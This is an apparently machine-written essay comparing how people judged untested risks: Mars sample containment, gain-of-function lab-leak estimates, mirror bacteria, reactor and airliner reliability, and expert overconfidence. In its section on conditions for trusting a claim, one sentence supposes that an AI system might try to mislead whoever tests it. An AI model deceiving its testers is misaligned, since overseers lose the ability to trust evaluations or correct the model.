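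The lack of an epidemic after the Moon landings is therefore no evidence that the quarantine worked. It supports the scientists who thought the Moon was lifeless, but Mars once had rivers and lakes, so their confidence does not automatically apply there.

### Containing samples from Mars

In 2012 the European Science Foundation, advising ESA, proposed that a Mars sample mission should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle wider than 0.01 micrometres, which is narrower than any known virus.

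The proposal avoids the unknown biology by limiting escape instead of harm. For a disaster to happen, the sample must contain life, the life must escape, and it must be able to spread and do damage on Earth. Nobody can estimate well how likely the sample is to contain life, or how likely that life is to spread and do damage if it escapes. Setting both chances to one makes the chance of escape an upper bound on the risk. The Los Alamos physicists took the same approach when they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse.

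Kent's question about how small the bound on a collider's risk needs to be also applies here. If an escape were certain to kill all eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of escape would amount to 8,000 expected deaths. The actual risk is probably far lower, since most organisms are harmless to people and a Martian one would have evolved without Earth-like animals to infect. But that argument relies on general biology rather than any observation of Martian life.

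Engineers cannot demonstrate a one-in-a-million release rate by trial either. By the rule of three, they would need three million capsules to return without a leak. They have to test seals, filters and crash protection separately and combine the results, so they face the same problem of common causes as reactor analysts. A hard landing, for example, could break several seals at once.

COSPAR classes every sample return from Mars as "restricted". It forbids a landing that destroys the capsule and requires missions to contain unsterilised samples and any unsterilised hardware that touched Mars. Scientists may distribute material only after sterilising it by a proven method or testing it for life and biological hazards.

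Researchers can prove a sterilisation method only on Earth life, and strong heat or radiation may destroy the chemical traces they want to study. Hazard tests can cover only some of the species that an organism in the samples might harm. COSPAR acknowledges that universal hazard tests or proven sterilisation might not be credible until researchers have looked for evidence of life in the samples. Microbes from Earth can cause a false alarm that keeps harmless samples in containment, so a clean outbound spacecraft makes the returned samples easier to assess.

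If containment may have failed and sterilisation is impossible, COSPAR instructs missions to abandon the samples and keep the spacecraft away from the Earth and the Moon. Controllers can use this last resort only if they detect the fault before the capsule is committed to landing.

### What Martian meteorites can show

Some researchers consider such precautions excessive because asteroid impacts already throw rocks off Mars, and a few eventually land on Earth. A common estimate is about half a tonne a year. At that rate, Earth receives 500 grams, the amount China hopes to bring back, about every nine hours. This has gone on for billions of years without any known harm.

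COSPAR accepts a similar argument for small bodies and icy worlds. It asks six questions, one of which is whether equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally. A clear "yes" to any of the six means samples need no containment. Samples from the two moons of Mars are also unrestricted, according to a presentation by COSPAR's planetary protection panel (COSPAR (2025)). Samples from Mars itself are not exempt from containment.

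Meteorites may differ from collected samples in the way that matters most, just as cosmic rays may differ from the collider beams that physicists compared them with. The shock of an impact tends to destroy soft rock, so most Martian meteorites are hard volcanic rocks, while mission scientists prefer sediments from places that once had water. Most meteorites also spend hundreds of thousands or millions of years exposed to radiation in space, whereas a spacecraft would bring its samples home in sealed containers within a few years.

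The record of harmlessness is also incomplete. Geologists could hardly tell whether a Martian microbe had caused an extinction hundreds of millions of years ago, and Tegmark and Bostrom's objection about survivors also applies. The meteorites are good evidence that ordinary Martian rock is not dangerous after a long journey, but much weaker evidence about an organism that lives in sheltered ground and could not survive the trip in a meteorite.

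### Who will bring samples back

NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples in Jezero Crater since 2021, but NASA has no mission to fetch them. Under its joint plan with ESA, a rocket would have lifted the samples into orbit around Mars, where an ESA spacecraft would have picked them up. The estimated cost grew to $11 billion, and *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026) reports that the samples would not have arrived until 2040. NASA ended the project in 2025. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026) reports that a new team will spend a year studying alternatives from January 2027, including whether NASA can remove some of the constraints. ESA plans to launch its Rosalind Franklin rover in 2028, but it will not return samples.

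China is therefore likely to be first. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch in 2028 and return in 2031. *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* (Deng, 2026) reports that the mission will drill below the surface. *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that China expects to choose a landing site by the end of 2026, using criteria that include past water and habitability. These choices improve the chance of finding traces of life, but they also weaken the comparison with meteorites.

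China plans to build a planetary protection laboratory in Hefei, where staff will open, process and sterilise the samples and assess their biological risk (People's Daily, *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission*, 2026). An official at another laboratory that will help run it said China will follow COSPAR's policies (David, *China Moves Forward on Mars Sample Return Mission*, 2026). The work in Hefei, unlike the capsule's landing, can be rehearsed many times before 2031 with harmless Earth microbes. Laboratories that handle known pathogens can also provide records of how often their containment fails.

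## Gain-of-function research: reviewing experiments before they are done

Records of failed containment are also central to the dispute over gain-of-function research, such as altering viruses to learn what would make them more dangerous. Reviewers have to judge the risk of an experiment before anyone knows what it will produce.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines a gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes are common in nature, and most research on them is uncontroversial. The dispute is about work that may make a pathogen spread more easily between people or harm them more. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes the definition that US officials adopted in 2017, under which a potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably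 among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counts as "enhanced" if someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence.

The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu. As *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* recounts, the virus had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, looked for genetic markers that would warn health agencies if the virus was becoming more contagious. In doing so, they created versions that spread more easily between mammals. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked them to hold back publication while it examined the security risks. In January 2012 the researchers and their colleagues agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports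 that they did not end the pause until a year later.

The main risk is that a lab worker catches an altered virus and starts a pandemic. Nobody can measure the probability of this by experiment. Researchers even have to estimate how well the virus spreads between people from tests on ferrets.

Past accidents give some evidence about the individual steps. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Only the Beijing accident led to further infections, and health workers stopped that outbreak after about nine cases. If each city counts as one trial, the virus spread in one trial out of three, which is consistent with a true chance of spread anywhere from about 1% to 90%. Even a pandemic may not provide conclusive evidence, since scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals.

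### Two calculations from similar data

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that even a moderate research programme would put many lives at risk. They considered ten laboratories working for ten years, each with a 0.2% chance per year of infecting a worker. The chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. If one infection in ten spreads widely, the programme has nearly a 2% chance of causing an extensive outbreak.

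Later that year Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, extended the calculation to deaths.

1. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, which gives the rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. Models of influenza outbreaks put the chance that one infected worker starts a wide spread at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
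3. A pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. This corresponds to about a third of the world catching a virus that kills between 0.1% and 60% of those infected.
4. At the higher chance of a pandemic, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. At the lower chance it is a tenth of that.

Fouchier answered in 2015 that these figures did not apply to his laboratory. None of the four infections was viral, and his staff were vaccinated, worked with sealed cabinets and respirators, and had access to antiviral drugs and isolation rooms after any exposure. He lowered the risk estimate to account for these precautions and arrived at less than one outbreak every 33 billion years.

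| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year, from past infections | Much lower, because of the type of agent, the equipment and vaccination |
| The infection gets past treatment and isolation | No separate factor | A further large reduction |
| It spreads widely | 5–60% | Very unlikely once the earlier safeguards have worked |
| Overall chance | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year | Less than 1 in 33 billion per year |

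The two results differ by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million because of the credit that Fouchier gave to safeguards. For example, seven safeguards that each reduced the risk tenfold, and failed independently, would together reduce it by a factor of 10 million. Chance variation in the infection data explains almost none of the gap, since four infections in 2,000 laboratory-years are compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Leaving out the bacterial and fungal infections does not explain it either. By the rule of three, no viral infections in 2,000 laboratory-years would still allow a rate as high as 0.15%, and many of those laboratories did not handle viruses.

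Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may overstate the risk in an unusually careful one. But the average already includes some of the benefit of high containment, and his own laboratory's record could not show how much lower its risk was. Even 20 years without an infection would rule out only infection rates above about 15% per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that Fouchier lacked data for such large reductions and could not assume that the safeguards were independent. Treatment and isolation, for instance, help only if someone notices the exposure. If a fifth of infections come from unnoticed exposures, these two measures can reduce the risk at most fivefold. An unnoticed exposure is thus a common-cause failure, since it defeats both measures at once, just as a flood can disable several generators.

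Some accidents also bypass the safeguards an analyst has listed. In early 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent a supposedly mild flu virus to a poultry laboratory. The sample was contaminated with H5N1, which the recipients discovered after their chickens died. Nobody was infected. A risk calculation based on cabinets and respirators would not have included a wrongly labelled sample.

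The possibility of argument failure weakens Fouchier's figure much more than it weakens the higher estimate. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that Fouchier's calculation is sound, and thinks the risk is one in 10,000 per year if it is not. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or about one in a million per year, which is some 33,000 times Fouchier's figure. With the death tolls in step 3, this gives between 2 and 1,400 expected deaths per year. The higher estimate is not well established either, because the range for the number of deaths alone spans a factor of 700. Multiplying the factors does not remove the uncertainty in the most important one, as with the chance that a microbe grows on Mars.

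Lipsitch and Galvani argued that a low risk would not by itself justify the experiments. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for medical experiments on people, which requires that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no safer method can provide the same benefits. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, explains that reviewers should therefore compare an experiment with safer work on the same problem. An experiment deserves little credit for speeding up vaccine design if research on harmless viruses would speed it up just as much.

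### Measuring the change in risk

The US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014 and asked the NSABB for advice. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out an independent assessment of the risks and benefits (NSABB, 2016). *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the eight-month study, which had three parts covering accidents, deliberate misuse such as theft, and benefits. The part on accidents was fully quantitative, while the part on misuse was only partly quantitative.

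Gryphon Scientific borrowed some of the methods in its *Risk & Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* from industries with longer safety records. The bibliography lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on fault trees and a guide to hazard evaluation from the chemical industry. Reactor analysts can count how often a type of pump fails to start, but Gryphon said that comparable data on human error in biology laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would infect anyone. Laboratories may report an infection or a spill, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many hours were worked or procedures performed, and how many mistakes went unreported.

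Gryphon therefore compared modified viruses with natural ones in the same setting, so that the chance of an accident, the worst unknown, cancels out. If an infected worker would start a pandemic in one case out of 100 with a natural virus and in one out of 10 with a modified one, work with the modified virus is ten times as likely to start a pandemic, whatever the chance that a worker is infected.

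| Assumed infection rate | Pandemic risk, natural virus | Pandemic risk, modified virus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 laboratory-years | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 500,000 laboratory-years | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5 million | 10 |

The ratio is the same in both rows, so Gryphon could rank experiments without settling the dispute between Fouchier and his critics. After rejecting the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk figure, the NRC had similarly let its staff use the study's methods to rank accidents. But a ratio cannot show whether an experiment is safe enough, because a tenfold increase may be acceptable in the second row and unacceptable in the first. The accident rate cancels out of the ratio only if workers handle both viruses the same way and the modification does not make infection itself more likely.

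The apparent risk of a modified virus also depends on the strain it is compared with. A modified flu virus may look very dangerous compared with an ordinary seasonal strain but no worse than the 1918 pandemic strain. Casagrande put using the 1918 strain for comparison on the agenda of a National Academies meeting in February 2016.

Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's thousand-page report. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had less than a month to comment on it. Klotz considered it nearly impossible to follow the whole analysis in that time and examined only the chapter on accidents (Klotz 2015, *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*).

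### From a pause to a funding ban

The NSABB recommended ending the pause once the government had a system for reviewing the riskiest projects. In December 2017 the health department introduced such a system and resumed funding. Officials would review each project expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding it, and would judge its risk without a numerical limit. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, wanted the government to publish each review before the work began and to require approval by a senior official. Publication would have let outsiders check the argument, as physicists could with the collider reports.

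A broader policy followed in May 2024, combining the rules for these pathogens with those for other biological research open to misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research". The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

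The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. A new independent board reviews projects that might fall under the ban to check that they do not. The ban does not cover purely computational work or private funding, although institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind.

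Under the policy, researchers must now predict an experiment's result as well as argue that containment will hold. A result counts as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely. This threshold is the same however many people the result might kill. An outcome that could kill millions may be too great a risk even if experts call it highly unlikely. Kent made this objection to the collider bounds.

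If a project may have unexpectedly produced a banned result, the policy says researchers must stop at once and notify officials within 24 hours. This can prevent further work on a dangerous virus, but by then the virus already exists. The rule also depends on researchers recognising what they have made, and those who fail to may lose federal funding for up to five years. That penalty encourages caution, but it may also discourage researchers from starting harmless work close to what the policy bans.

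Even scientists who had called for tighter rules had mixed reactions, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Part of the uncertainty comes from the policy's text, which prohibits dangerous research outright but adds in a footnote that the benefits for medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. The same report says 40 projects have been paused since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so the calculation for pandemic influenza hardly applies to them.

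CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the broad categories because it expects them to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. Better facilities could reduce the chance of an accident, but the dispute with Fouchier shows how hard it would be to measure the reduction.

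The rules are still incomplete. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review board and until 17 November to publish guidance. Another passage allows 180 days for agency guidance, which would be mid-January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes* still told researchers to watch for the guidance, and NIH was keeping the flagged projects paused until it arrived.

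### Asilomar and the worst-case experiments

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. This posed a new risk that they could partly test. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. After a voluntary pause on some experiments, about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most work under containment that matched the estimated danger, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 NIH issued binding guidelines for the research it funded.

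The guidelines rested mainly on judgement, so NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led an experiment designed to find the feared effect if it existed. Their group put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into a weakened laboratory strain of gut bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. They chose polyoma as a worst case, because even a tiny amount of escaping virus should have caused a detectable infection. The results, published in 1979, showed that the viral DNA was far less infectious inside the bacteria than the virus itself. Together with evidence that the weakened strain survived poorly in the gut, they helped persuade NIH to start relaxing the rules that year.

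This was a bounding argument based on an experiment. Its weak point was the claim that polyoma in this strain was close to the worst case, since one virus and one kind of bacterium cannot represent every combination. But NIH could relax the rules in stages and watch what happened, and decades of widespread use have since passed without a known epidemic. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and regulate low-risk research less.

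This approach does not transfer well to influenza. Rowe and Martin could use a mouse virus because they were testing whether bacteria would spread viral genes at all. With an altered flu virus, researchers need to know whether that particular virus spreads among people. A pessimistic test would mean making the most transmissible virus possible, which is the experiment critics want to prevent. Researchers could still test the safeguards with harmless substitutes, for example by measuring how often staff miss a leak in a rehearsal. Such tests would supply some of the error rates that Gryphon lacked.

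### Mirror bacteria

CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how a group of 38 scientists asked their colleagues in December 2024 not to build mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules, like hands, come in left and right forms that do not match when laid on top of each other. Known life almost always uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The group thought nobody was likely to be able to build one for at least another decade.

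The warning is based on theory. Immune systems detect many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might miss much of a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to infect or digest it. It could therefore infect people, animals and plants and persist in the environment. The group argued that it could probably live on nutrients that have no handedness, even though much of the food available to it would have the wrong handedness.

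Each step has some support, but nobody has observed them together. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and measure how strongly the cells respond. But to test whether a whole mirror organism would spread in soil, they would have to make one. There is no known natural experiment either. The absence of mirror life on Earth does not show that it would fail, since it may never have arisen.

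Weak evidence can justify a ban on making mirror organisms, because a needless ban would only stop biologists from making one kind of organism, while building a dangerous one may do irreversible harm. Most of the expected medical benefits would survive a ban, since they come from individual mirror molecules, which the body breaks down more slowly than ordinary ones, and not from whole organisms. For influenza, by contrast, supporters of gain-of-function research claim that a ban would lead to deaths by leaving health agencies less prepared.

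*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a bad idea. Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is harder. Making mirror proteins could yield new drugs, but large enough sets of mirror parts would bring a complete cell closer. Banning every mirror molecule would lose most of the benefits, while banning only the finished organism might come too late to stop someone who already has all the parts. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who think mirror organisms will become possible are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research.

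A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 classifies the "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Work on mirror molecules remains eligible for federal funding unless it has a substantial risk of producing a mirror organism. No government has yet banned mirror life by law, and scientists disagree about whether one should at this stage.

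*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that a way to detect mirror life may also be within reach. Monitoring could expose a secret project or a small leak, and early warning would improve the chance of containing it. But once a self-reproducing organism had spread through soil or the sea, detecting it would not provide a way to remove it.

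## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main claims from the seven cases and how each one fared.

| Case | Claim made in advance | Main evidence | Outcome | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Fault and event trees | One in about 3,840 US reactor-years, more often worldwide | Shared causes, floods and operators' decisions underestimated |
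| First atomic bomb | The air cannot ignite | Bounding argument | No ignition | One reaction overlooked, without effect on the conclusion |
| Castle Bravo | 4 to 8 megatons | Calculation from nuclear theory | 15 megatons | Reaction missing from the model |
| Particle colliders | Collisions cannot destroy the Earth | Cosmic rays, dense stars, theory | No catastrophe so far | Early bounds weaker than physicists suggested |
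| Ageing warheads | Old designs still work | Past tests, inspection, simulation | Unknown | None known |
| Laser fusion | Ignition by September 2012 | Simulation, partial tests | Ignition in December 2022 | Several disturbances underestimated |
| Space Shuttle | One loss in 100,000 flights (managers) | Judgement, safe flights | Two losses in 135 flights | Damage mistaken for margin |
| Orion heat shield | A steeper return will reduce damage | Heating tests, one earlier flight | Damage fell about tenfold | Earlier tests had used the wrong heating |
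| Asteroid deflection | Orbit 7 to 40 minutes shorter | Conservation of momentum, simulation | 33 minutes | Asteroid's mass probably overestimated |
| Apollo quarantine | Lunar organisms will not escape | Containment procedures | Nothing to contain | Many breaches |
| Gain-of-function research | From one pandemic in 1,000 laboratory-years to one in 33 billion years | Past infections, credit for safeguards | Unknown | Safeguards treated as independent |

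These rows are more useful for comparing errors than for estimating a success rate, because people write more about failures than about instruments that worked. Where someone found an error, the basic science was usually sound and the mistake was in applying it. Whether the mistake mattered depended largely on the margin. The reaction overlooked before the first atomic bomb test did not matter because the calculation already exaggerated the heating. The one overlooked at Castle Bravo made the yield nearly double the highest prediction.

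### Four conditions for trusting an untested claim

An untested claim seems more trustworthy if people understand the mechanism, know which way an error would be dangerous, and have tested something that matches the real system in the respects that matter, and if the system does not change in response to the test. Each condition fits some of the cases but has problems in others.

Understanding the mechanism helped astronomers predict where asteroid 2008 TC3 would hit, using the law of gravity and less than a day of observations. But the designers of Castle Bravo also understood fusion, and they still underestimated the bomb's yield. A correct theory can also be misapplied. Ord and colleagues cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. Its navigators relied on the same law of gravity as the astronomers.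 People also don't always need to understand the whole mechanism. Someone planning to deflect an asteroid by hitting it with a spacecraft can count on transferring at least the spacecraft's own momentum without knowing how the rock will break.

Analysts who know which conditions would make an outcome worse can deliberately assume more extreme ones than they expect. The Los Alamos physicists did this when they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. Testing Orion's heat shield with stronger heating than it would meet in flight also seemed cautious, but the milder heating in flight caused the cracks.

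In a reactor it is even harder to tell which direction of error is dangerous, as the neglect of small pipe breaks before Three Mile Island showed. Exaggerating one kind of accident can also draw money and attention away from others. Siu and colleagues explain that the NRC therefore wants realistic risk assessments and leaves the caution to the decision-maker. The NRC's advisers warned in 1991 that if both the analyst and the regulator add caution, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered".

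DART met the third condition unusually well because it hit a real asteroid at full scale. Mars Observer did not meet it, because its builders relied on experience with Earth satellites. The sociologist John Downer describes a "problem of relevance", which is that nobody can list in advance every respect in which a test must resemble real use. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) gives the example of regulators who fire dead birds into jet engines from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but specialists still argue about the right species, number and speed. Software tests can miss errors because their inputs are smaller than those in real use. Ord and colleagues describe an error in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in very large lists.

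The fourth condition holds for asteroids, whose paths do not change when astronomers observe them. It fails for microbes, because each treatment leaves a tougher population than the one before. In gain-of-function research, the test can even create the danger, as the H5N1 experiments did. As Shuttles kept returning safely with damaged O-rings, some people at NASA became more willing to accept the damage, so later flights tested an organisation with lower standards. An AI system might react in a way that none of these cases shows, by trying to mislead the tester.

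Where possible, knowing which direction of error is dangerous gives the best protection, because deliberately exaggerating in that direction can also cover mistakes nobody has identified. But people often discover that they misjudged the direction, or overlooked a difference between test and use, only when something unexpected happens.

### How airliners became reliable

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessment of a complex technology. If so, engineers should not be able to achieve extreme reliability through tests and models, let alone prove it beforehand.

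1. Since no test can last a billion hours, engineers test the parts and use a model to calculate the reliability of the whole.
2. The result is right only if the tests and the model include everything that could cause a failure.
3. The more reliable the system has to be, the rarer the causes that matter. For one failure in 10,000 hours, engineers can ignore a combination of events that arises once in a million hours. For one in a billion, they cannot.
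4. At that level, at least one mistaken belief about the system almost certainly remains. Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents", because engineers had good reasons for the mistaken belief and everyone has good reason to expect such accidents.

One objection is that engineers do not need perfect knowledge to build things that work. The historian Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for ordinary products, where an imperfect model is good enough. Such a model is not good enough for a claim about a billion hours, because even a small doubt about it is much larger than the failure rate the engineer wants to demonstrate.

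Airliners nevertheless reach these levels. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer puts the average time between failures of their critical systems at more than a billion hours. By an estimate from the 1990s, a passenger would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to face even odds of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about one in 10 million per flight.

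Downer argues that regulators actually predict this reliability from how earlier airliners performed, rather than from tests and models. They check that the changes are small and expect the new type to do about as well. This works because manufacturers have refined the same basic design for some seventy years. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

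The aviation industry also had to learn from accidents to improve reliability. In the 1950s, investigators of the crashes of de Havilland's Comet airliners found that stress had cracked the fuselage at the corners of its openings, a weakness that earlier pressure tests had not revealed, so airliners now have rounded windows. Such lessons are often specific, so they remain useful only while the design stays much the same.

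Concorde, the supersonic airliner, suggests that safety suffers without a stable design. It had new wings, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude, and its makers built only a few. It flew about 50,000 times and had one fatal crash, in 2000. If its risk had been one in 10 million per flight, the chance of a fatal crash in that many flights would have been 0.5%. Concorde was therefore probably less safe than ordinary airliners, though a single crash is consistent with any rate from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million.

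Reactors have the same problem. About 400 were running in 2011. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, the record would have been about ten times too short to prove the reliability that regulators required. Reactor designs also vary much more than airliner designs, so some experts argue that an accident at one plant isn't evidence about the others. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, a plant's years without accidents aren't evidence about the others either.

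Even with long experience of a design, engineers need tests and models to judge whether a change to it is small. Boeing's 737 MAX was an update of an airliner that had flown since the 1960s, but two crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Relying on a good record also assumes that the company still works as it did before. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because workers had left out bolts. Downer considers this more worrying than an obscure design flaw, because ordinary checks should have caught the missing bolts.

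The method that made airliners safe also required accidents that the industry could survive and study, so it cannot be used for a single mission or for an experiment that might destroy the planet. Downer's argument is a weaker objection to a simple bounding argument than to a reactor model, because a limit that follows from conservation of momentum does not require a list of everything that could go wrong.

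### What risk models are for

Practitioners of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) reply that critics wrongly expect it to predict accidents. Siu and colleagues compare a PRA to a model of two fair dice, which gives seven as the most likely total without predicting that the next throw will be a seven. In practice, PRA has been most successful at finding weaknesses before they cause an accident. Early studies drew attention to small pipe breaks, the complete loss of electric power, and backup equipment that regulators had not classed as important for safety. They also showed that the most dangerous accident sequences differ from plant to plant, which an average accident rate cannot reveal.

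This is a good defence of the method, and it holds even if the overall probability is wrong. But Siu and colleagues reject the view that only the qualitative insights matter, because the NRC also compares calculated accident frequencies with numerical guidelines. The NRC has also offered plants a looser limit on how brittle radiation may make a reactor vessel, partly because PRA estimates of the risk of cracking were much lower than earlier estimates. Downer's criticism applies to any number that helps justify a looser rule.

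The analyst's uncertainty also affects the number, because the NRC uses the mean of all the values the analyst considers possible. Suppose the middle estimate is one core-damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years, and the analyst is 90% sure that the true frequency is within a given factor of that estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean depends on that factor as follows.

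| 90% range around the middle estimate | Mean frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Within a factor of 100 | 1 in 2,000 |

The mean rises because the high values raise it more than the low ones reduce it. Overconfident analysts will therefore understate the risk even if their middle estimate is right.

### How far to trust experts' error bars

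Physics is a good place to look for overconfidence, because physicists have published error bars for over a century and later measurements can check them. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986, reprinted 2002) found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was found fifteen years later to be wrong by three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Until 1973, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones have since differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has explained why.

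A much larger study shows that these were not isolated cases. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in pairs. For two measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the same quantity, with uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, he calculated

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

For example, results of 100 ± 3 and 120 ± 4 differ by 20 with a combined uncertainty of 5, so *z* is 4. If the errors were normally distributed, *z* would exceed 5 in about six pairs out of ten million.

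| Type of measurement | Pairs with *z* above 2 | Pairs with *z* above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Any safety argument that converts a margin into a probability depends on how the errors are distributed. In the earlier warhead example, a margin of 5.6 standard deviations meant one chance in 120 million of falling short. If the errors were distributed like those in measurements of physical constants, the chance would be around 3%.

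Large disagreements mostly come from effects that researchers have not thought of, and repeating the measurement does not remove them. For five years, physicists at a collider near Geneva did not realise that electric currents leaking from a nearby railway were disturbing its magnets. Researchers can look for such effects by changing their instruments and methods, but cannot change everything at once. Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations influence them. Agreement between experts may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

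Good calibration in one task does not guarantee it in another. When six experienced national laboratories measured physical standards such as mass and length, extreme disagreements were far less common than among other groups. But the same laboratories did not do nearly as well in chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon.

Experts who estimate from judgement are usually overconfident too. A National Academies presentation summarises 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time. The ranges were generally too narrow. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that experts had expected to be right 75% of the time, and that laypeople did worse. The pandemic was more severe than most of the experts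 had predicted, but the 2014 Ebola outbreak was less severe than forecast, so correcting the forecasts in one fixed direction would not have helped in both cases.

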